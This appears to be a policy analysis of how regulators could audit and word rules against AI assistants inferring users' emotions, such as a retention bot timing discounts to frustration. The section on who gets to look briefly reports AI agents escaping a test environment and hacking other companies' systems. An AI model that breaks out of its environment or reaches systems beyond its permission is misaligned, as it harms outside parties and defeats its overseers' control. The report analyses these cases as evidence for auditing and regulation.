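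Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping activity in the middle layers changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from that activity. A probe's failure to detect annoyance is therefore weak evidence that annoyance plays no part in the offer.

Researchers have never agreed on how far to trust probes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, describes one study that concluded that probes can identify features a model uses. Another study removed properties such as parts of speech from a model and found that performance didn't necessarily drop much, even when a probe could detect the property well. Both findings can be correct for the models and properties examined, so a result for grammar or truth can't replace a test for annoyance.

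Adding a pattern tests something different from removing one. Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion patterns to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it chose between activities, and measured its preferences on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. The "hostile" pattern lowered an activity's score by an average of 303 points, and the "blissful" pattern raised it by 212. Emotion patterns can clearly influence what the model chooses, but only an experiment on calls could show whether a caller's annoyance activates them strongly enough to change an offer.

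*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) discusses evidence that removing information from a model can leave the model still able to recover it, or can damage related information. If the edited model made fewer offers because it no longer understood that the caller wanted to leave, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the original model had been exploiting anger.

### What the company wrote down

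An auditor can sometimes use records to settle what experiments can't, because people who plan to profit from users' annoyance usually have to explain the plan to their colleagues. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) counts logs, documentation and development records as audit evidence alongside test results. For the cancellation call, an auditor might find a design document for a feature that detects unhappy callers by tone, or a prompt telling the assistant to offer 20% off when someone sounds annoyed. The memory schema, which lists the fields an assistant can fill in, might include "mood".

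Product experiments are probably the most revealing. Companies routinely try two versions of a product on different customers and keep the one that earns more. If a company compared retention with and without tone of voice as an input, the results would show whether tone made a difference, and the experiment would show that the company wanted to know.

Training objectives are less clear evidence. A company might reward a voice model for every subscription it saves and never mention emotion. The model could still learn to treat annoyed callers differently, though the records would contain only "maximise retention". The absence of emotion from the records is therefore weak evidence that the assistant doesn't use annoyance. Records that do mention emotion can also mislead, because engineers may never have finished a feature described in a design document, or a "mood" field may be empty.

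How much each record proves depends on the rule. The AI Act defines emotion recognition by a system's purpose, so a prompt about annoyed callers is direct evidence, while a difference in offers is only circumstantial. Under a rule about use, the difference in offers would be the more direct evidence. The Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and logs, but for emotion recognition that duty doesn't start until December 2027. Until then, an auditor may have to rely on whatever records the company chose to keep.

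### Who gets to look

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that no one sees everything about an AI system. Internal teams have the deepest access to it, but users and outside researchers often see behaviour that doesn't turn up in controlled tests.

| Who is checking | What they can usually see | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Users and outside researchers | The assistant's replies and, in Europe, their own data | No access to prompts, product experiments or the internal activity of closed models |
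| Auditors the company hires | Whatever the contract allows, which may include internal activity and records | The company sets the terms |
| The European Commission | Information and model access that it demands from providers of general-purpose models | Staff, time and disputes over its powers |

Even outsiders whom a company invites in can often only send queries, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that their access depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe how narrow an investigation can be even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They investigated seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could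 also remove any non-public information from their report.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what they are measuring. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with different amounts of internal access, data and computing power. When the goal was to measure how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than internal access did. A matched-pair test measures much the same thing, so an outsider who can run enough queries might do nearly as well as an insider.

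Internal access mattered most for catching a developer who answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A company might likewise show auditors a better-behaved assistant than the one its customers get. The simulations for both tasks used small classifiers rather than chat assistants, so they are better evidence of which kind of access matters than of how much an auditor would need.

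Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

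The reach of these powers is also in dispute. In October the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Investigators may, however, get more time to impose fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure in which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

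These powers are aimed at the companies that make general models. National regulators are mainly responsible for checking whether a particular call centre infers its agents' emotions. The evidence may be split between the model's maker, which has access to the model's internal activity, and the call centre, which has the prompt, the customer files and the record of who got an offer.

### False alarms and the burden of proof

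Suppose a regulator tests 100 companies with 1,100 calls in each voice, and ten of them raise their offers from 20% to 25% for annoyed callers. On average, the test will catch eight of the ten and wrongly flag four or five of the other 90, so more than a third of the flagged companies will have treated both voices alike. Testing each company for ten emotions would produce more false alarms, because a company that kept the rule would then have about a 40% chance of at least one.

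If a regulator repeated the test on new calls and acted only when both tests found a difference, it would almost eliminate these false alarms but catch only six or seven of the ten offenders. It should probably accept missing the others when the penalty is a large fine, but a single positive test seems enough to justify asking for documents.

Someone then has to explain the difference in offers. If the regulator had to prove that the assistant attributed anger to callers, it would rarely succeed without a revealing document, because matched calls can't rule out every other explanation. The company would almost certainly fail if it had to prove that its model doesn't represent anger, since any capable model can understand "I'm furious". Even if the model's makers had tried to erase anger, the model might still represent it in a form their probes couldn't find.

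A compromise from European discrimination law might fit. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Similarly, a regulator could establish through repeated tests that annoyed callers get different offers, and the company would then have to show that something else explained the difference. The company is better placed to do this because it has the records and can easily run the extra versions of the call. A customer who suspects that an assistant exploited their temper has made only one call, and detecting even a five-point difference takes more than two thousand calls.

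The compromise would be hard on small companies that rent their assistant from a firm such as OpenAI or Google. They can hand over their prompts and logs but can't examine the model's internal activity. The supplier would have to help them, or the regulator would have to accept an explanation based only on matched calls and records.

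## Which wording of the rule would work?

Proving a breach achieves little if the rule forbids the wrong thing. Legislators could place the ban at any of six points:

1. *Representation ban.* An assistant may not form any internal representation of a person's mental state.
2. *Signal ban.* An assistant may not use a person's voice, face, movements or typing rhythm to infer their mental state.
3. *Label ban.* An assistant may not produce a statement, score or code that attributes a mental state to a person.
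4. *Storage ban.* A company may not keep an assistant's attribution of a mental state to a person after the conversation ends, or pass it to anyone else.
5. *Use ban.* A company may not use an assistant's inference about a person's mental state to sell to them, keep them as a customer or evaluate them at work.
6. *Consent rule.* An assistant may not infer a mental state that a person did not mean to convey, unless that person has agreed to it.

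Most people would presumably want the law to let an assistant respond to "I'm furious with my boss", a voice assistant slow down for a confused caller, and a companion app notice hints that a user is suicidal. They would probably want the law to stop a retention bot from timing a discount to a caller's frustration. They may disagree about a workplace assistant that summarises a team's mood from its messages, or an assistant that stores the note "user is lonely", because either could help or harm depending on who reads the result.

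| Case | Representation ban | Signal ban | Label ban | Storage ban | Use ban | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm furious with my boss" | Bans | Allows | Bans a reply that names the anger | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Slowing down for a confused caller | Bans | Bans if the assistant relies on tone | Allows | Allows | Allows | Bans unless the caller meant to show it |
| Noticing hints of suicide | Bans | Allows in text | Allows, but bans an alert | Allows, but bans an alert | Allows | Bans unless the user meant to hint |
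| Timing a discount to frustration | Bans | Bans if the bot relies on tone | Allows if the bot writes no label | Allows within one call | Bans | Allows if the caller showed it openly |
| Summarising a team's mood | Bans | Allows | Bans | Bans | Bans only its use in appraisals | Unclear |
| Storing "user is lonely" | Bans | Allows if it comes from text | Bans | Bans | Allows until the company sells with it | Allows if the user said so |

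### Representations, signals and labels

The representation ban would stop the retention bot, but it would also stop the other five assistants. Any capable model represents anger in some form, so the regulator could prove nearly every company in breach and would in effect choose which ones to punish. Yet the ban might miss a system that only predicts who will accept a discount.

Companies can easily show that they obey the signal ban by giving the assistant only a transcript. If the model receives sound, a regulator has to rely on matched calls instead. The ban wrongly stops the voice assistant from slowing down when a caller says "right, okay" in a way that plainly shows they are confused. It also wrongly permits a bot to time its discount to angry words.

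In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) illustrates the problem with an employer who receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score might come from a wearable device that records neural signals, or from the applicant's writing and old posts. The score and the decision are the same either way, but a law about neural data would protect the applicant only if the score came from the device. Horiuchi accepts that the source sometimes matters, for example when a device is invasive, but thinks it should add duties rather than determine whether the law applies.

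The label ban is easier to enforce because labels appear in transcripts and in messages between programs. But it would stop the assistant from replying "You sound furious", an ordinary way of showing it has listened, and it would stop a companion app from telling a crisis counsellor why it was raising an alarm. Exceptions for repeating what someone has said and for emergencies would fix both problems.

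The harder problem is that the retention bot can act on frustration without naming it, or while calling it something else. Horiuchi would disregard the name and ask what the output is for, so the rule would cover a "propensity" score if the company treated it as evidence of someone's state of mind. This closes the loophole, but the regulator then has to prove what the company took the score to mean.

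### Records, uses and consent

The storage ban lets an assistant respond to a user's mood but requires it to discard the inference afterward. The ban would wrongly stop an assistant from remembering that a user is grieving when the user wants it to, and from alerting a suicidal user's emergency contact, so it needs exceptions for user requests and for safety. It doesn't stop a customer-retention bot from detecting frustration and offering a discount within the same call.

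Outsiders can find some breaches. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, invented two users with personal details so unusual that an assistant could hardly have guessed them. They chatted as these users with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, then questioned the assistants in new sessions. On average, the memory that users could see revealed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still disclosed some of the details, including ones about health and self-harm.

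An auditor could use the same method to look for a note about loneliness, but an assistant with access to old chats might newly infer from them that the user is lonely. The auditor would therefore have to switch off that access, as Jarin and colleagues did in some of their tests. Even then, a disclosure would show that the assistant had kept something, but not that it was a judgement about the user's state of mind.

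People seem to mind an AI platform passing on its inferences about them more than keeping them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 18 regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chats. Their average comfort with the AI platform using an inference was 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf. This supports limiting transfers more than banning memory, though these 18 regular users may well be more comfortable with the platform than other people are.

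The use ban gives the expected answer in the four clear cases but does less well with the team's mood. A manager who has read that one member of the team seems resentful can't forget it at the next appraisal, and nobody could easily prove that it affected the rating. The ban also misses any purpose the legislators forgot to list, such as setting an insurance premium. It wrongly covers a shop assistant bot that recommends an aisle seat to someone who says they are afraid of flying, because the bot is using a mental state to make a sale.

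Violations are easier to prove than under the representation ban, since a regulator can compare offers. But matched calls alone can't show that the company used an inference about a mental state, so a bot that only predicts whether someone will accept an offer might again escape the rule.

The same study gives some support to the intuition behind the consent rule, which depends on what people mean to convey. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, rating them 1.74 on average, compared with 3.17 for intrusive inferences that didn't surprise them. When one participant saw an inference that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't say it was wrong, but she hadn't expected the system to infer this from her earlier conversations.

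The average comfort rating for all 215 inferences was about 4 out of 5, even though the users had stated none of them outright. A consent rule would require permission for many inferences that caused little discomfort. It would also require the companion app to ignore an unintended hint that a user is suicidal, unless the user had agreed in advance to be monitored for such hints.

The consent rule doesn't cover the retention bot whenever callers show their frustration on purpose. Consent also doesn't make an inference correct. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of young people's private social-media messages, separates two risks: a model may infer something true that a person did not intend to reveal, or it may attribute a state to them that the data don't support. The consent rule addresses only the first. In the ChatGPT study, participants judged 22 of the 215 inferences to be both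 inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one of these cases, the user had pasted in a job description, and the system took it to be about the user.

The consent rule would be hard for a regulator to enforce, because proving a breach means proving what someone meant to convey. In the team's messages, for example, an employee who writes "another pointless meeting" to a colleague has conveyed irritation to that colleague, but not to the manager who reads the assistant's summary. The rule would have to specify the intended audience as well as the intended meaning.

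### Requiring a justification

Instead of forbidding an inference, the law could make a company justify it. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose such a rule for what they call high-risk inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if nobody can readily verify it and a company uses it for an important decision. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, the company would have to explain:

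- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

Afterwards, people could challenge an inference they considered unreasonable and offer further information. German law once had a similar rule for credit scores. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred lenders from basing a prediction on someone's address alone.

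For the retention bot, these questions cover both complaints about emotion recognition. The company could probably satisfy the reliability requirement by showing that its forecasts match what callers later do. It would have more trouble justifying frustration as a basis for deciding who gets a discount. The right would apply only if the inference invaded privacy or the discount counted as an important decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt take "important" to mean having legal or similarly significant effects, and report that the EU's privacy regulators have given differential pricing as an example.

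The note "user is lonely" would more easily count as an invasion of privacy, and the mood summary might count if it could damage an employee's standing. The assistant that responds to open anger and the one that slows down would normally need no justification. The companion app would probably need one, because a suspicion of suicidal thoughts is among the most private inferences, but its maker could easily explain the purpose.

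Letting users challenge an inference may not change much. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish verifiable inferences (someone owns a home) from predictions and opinions (someone will default on a loan). A company has good reason to correct a mistake about home ownership. But if a user denies being lonely, the company can keep its opinion, because the proposal leaves companies free to evaluate people as they see fit. Wachter and Mittelstadt hope the exchange will sometimes persuade companies.

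The right also suits a credit score better than a general assistant. A lender calculates one kind of score for one purpose and can describe it beforehand. An assistant may infer during a conversation about recipes that someone has stopped eating properly, which nobody at the company will have listed in advance. The company could justify a feature that times discounts by detecting frustration, but could hardly justify everything its model might infer. Regulators could prove that a company had filed no justification for a known feature. They would have more trouble deciding whether a justification was good enough, and Wachter and Mittelstadt say that companies shouldn't weigh harm against benefit on their own.

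### Requiring silence when unsure

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, offer a statistical way to limit mistakes. Their system forecasts whether a speaker's emotional state is about to change and says nothing unless it is confident enough. A legislator could turn this into a rule that an assistant must abstain unless its error stays below a set limit. To find the level of confidence to require, an engineer would:

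1. set the limit, α, at 10% for example;
2. run the system on n past dialogues for which the right answers are known;
3. work out, for each dialogue and each possible confidence threshold λ, what share of the system's forecasts were wrong, counting a dialogue with no forecasts as 0;
4. replace that share with the worst one at λ or any higher threshold, since a stricter threshold can remove correct forecasts and leave wrong ones;
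5. average the results to get R(λ), and choose the lowest threshold that satisfies the condition below.

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 past dialogues and a limit of 10%, R(λ) can be at most about 9.1%. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the system stays silent throughout. This method keeps the expected share of wrong forecasts in the next dialogue at or below α, provided that dialogue comes from the same mix as the past ones. In all 12 configurations that Wen and colleagues tested, the average share stayed within the limit.

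The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because dialogues in which the system makes no forecast count as zero error. In one configuration, using dialogues from *Friends* and a 10% limit, the average error was 7.7% across all dialogues but 57% in those where the system made any forecast. The overall average was low because the system made forecasts in only about one dialogue in seven. Wen and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover the higher figure, which is the one that matters to someone the system has just made a forecast about. A legal limit should therefore apply to the error rate among the inferences an assistant acts on.

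A system that abstains also misses most of what it is meant to detect. Wen and colleagues set a separate threshold for alarms that an emotion was about to change. With the 10% limit, the share of real changes the system caught fell from 53% to 1.6% on the *Friends* dialogues, and from 66% to 6% on a collection of everyday conversations. A companion app that stayed silent this often would be of little use to someone in danger, though these tests didn't measure suicide detection.

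The confidence scores need testing too. Wen and colleagues had two open language models score their confidence in each forecast. Discarding the least confident forecasts improved the smaller model's results in all six comparisons but worsened the larger model's results in all six.

An abstention rule could reasonably govern the label "annoyed" in a customer's file, where a wrong entry does more harm than a missing one. But the rule would also help the retention department, because a bot would waste fewer discounts if it offered them only when it had fairly strong evidence that the caller was frustrated.

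### Ban the inference, or regulate its use?

The best argument for a broad ban is that companies change what they use inferences for. An inference that helps a caller today will still be available when the company needs more revenue, and the people who promised not to exploit it may have left.

Crisis Text Line, a helpline people message when in distress, shows how far the use of data can shift from its original purpose. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris.ai, a customer-support business, used anonymised data from the helpline to develop AI that helps customer-service agents understand sentiment in chats. The helpline ended the arrangement in 2022 after public criticism. EPIC argued that such commercial use "crosses an ethical line" however thoroughly the helpline had processed the data.

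Advertising in chat assistants gives companies a similar temptation. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, lists the "context and intent" of the current conversation among the factors that determine which ad appears. The reuse is limited so far. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that the ads depend on the current topic, not on past chats or memories. But OpenAI says that when ad personalisation is on, the system also considers some signals from a user's wider activity in ChatGPT.

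Information can also spread without anyone deciding to sell it. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini revealed stored information in emails to other people at a rate of 31.9%. An assistant can't reveal a conclusion that its user is lonely if it never drew one.

These examples support limits on data more than a ban on inference. Crisis Text Line shared conversation data with Loris.ai, and the data would have been just as useful to Loris.ai if no program at the helpline had ever inferred a mood. A ban on inference would also have stopped the helpline from using software to find the texters in most danger. A company that obeyed the ban could still run a new model over its old transcripts, unless the law made it delete them or barred their use for a new purpose. Dash and colleagues found that extracting memories from every message, rather than only from the ones ChatGPT had chosen, would reveal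 even more sensitive information.

Those who would regulate only harmful use argue that the harm lies in what a company does. Their rule lets assistants understand people, and regulators can look for breaches in offers and appraisals rather than in a model's internal activity. It also covers systems that record nothing and don't identify their users. Wachter and Mittelstadt give the example of a shopping trolley that suggests products based on its contents and how fast the customer pushes it, which can influence what the customer buys without a name or customer file.

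Horiuchi calls this the most serious alternative to regulating inferences, and agrees that it should prevail wherever a law can define the harmful act directly and make someone responsible for it. Horiuchi's objection is that a rule about use applies late. By the time an employer rejects an applicant as unstable, the score may have passed through several companies, and the employer may not know how anyone produced it. Horiuchi would therefore require earlier companies to record how they obtained an inference, limit who receives it and let people contest it before anyone uses it. This is a good argument for the loneliness note and the team summary, which can be passed on to others, but a weaker one for a voice assistant that slows down for one caller and stores nothing.

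Horiuchi's own scheme combines the approaches. It covers a technologically produced representation that someone treats as evidence of an identifiable person's mental state, but not a model's general ability to produce one. Most covered practices remain legal, with duties that increase with the stakes. Apart from certain interventions that operate without consent, Horiuchi would presumptively prohibit a practice only if it met three conditions:

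- the company acts covertly, or the person can't reasonably refuse;
- the inference concerns a "core attribute", such as mental health, political commitment or intention;
- the company uses it for a major decision, or to exploit a susceptibility in a way meant to impair the person's judgement.

The retention bot might not be prohibited under this scheme. Horiuchi says that core attributes do not include every momentary reaction, and frustration on a phone call is probably a momentary reaction. An intention to cancel could count as a core attribute, so the outcome may depend on whether the company describes its bot as detecting frustration or detecting customers who are about to leave. Even if the intention did count, the regulator would have to show that the discount was meant to impair the caller's judgement. Otherwise the bot would face only baseline duties, such as notice and purpose limits.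 Horiuchi acknowledges that the thresholds are provisional and that nobody has tested the scheme in practice.

### A use ban that doesn't mention mental states

A limit on use can require a company to infer how people feel. OpenAI's *Ad policies* exclude ads from certain conversations that involve personal hardship or emotional vulnerability. To apply this policy, OpenAI must assess whether a conversation discloses such a situation, and a passing reference may not be enough. If inference were banned, the company would have to either show ads to people in distress or show none to anyone.

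A Utah law avoids this difficulty. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* explains, the law bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from using a user's input to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. A supplier can comply without working out what anyone feels, because the law covers all of the user's input.

Legislators could rewrite the use ban in the same way: *a company may not use how a customer speaks or writes to decide whether, when or on what terms to make them an offer.* This wording stops the retention bot whether it detects frustration or only forecasts who will accept an offer. It permits the assistant to notice that a caller is confused and slow down, or to notice that a caller is afraid and delay a bank transfer.

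This wording also makes matched calls much better evidence. If callers who say the same words in different voices get different offers, the regulator doesn't have to establish whether the assistant responded to anger, loudness or clipped speech, because the rule forbids responding to any of them. The company could still argue that the assistant misheard a word, but the transcripts would help settle that.

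The rewritten ban doesn't cover what customers say, so a company could still withhold a discount from someone who types "I'm furious, but I can't afford to switch." Utah's wording would prevent this, but on a customer line it would also stop an assistant from offering a cheaper plan to someone who asks for one. An exception for answering requests would help, but customers who don't know they can ask would still miss the cheaper plan unless the assistant asked everyone who cancels whether they wanted to hear the offers. Companies would dislike that because patient customers would get discounts too.

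Selling is easier to regulate this way than management, because an offer leaves a record and a manager's opinion of someone may not. For the workplace assistant, a limit on what it passes on is more practical: *an assistant may not give managers a summary from which they could work out how an individual feels.* An inspector could check this by reading the summaries. The assistant could tell the head of a department of 200 that people are unhappy with the new rota, but telling the manager of a team of three that morale is low might reveal how individuals feel.
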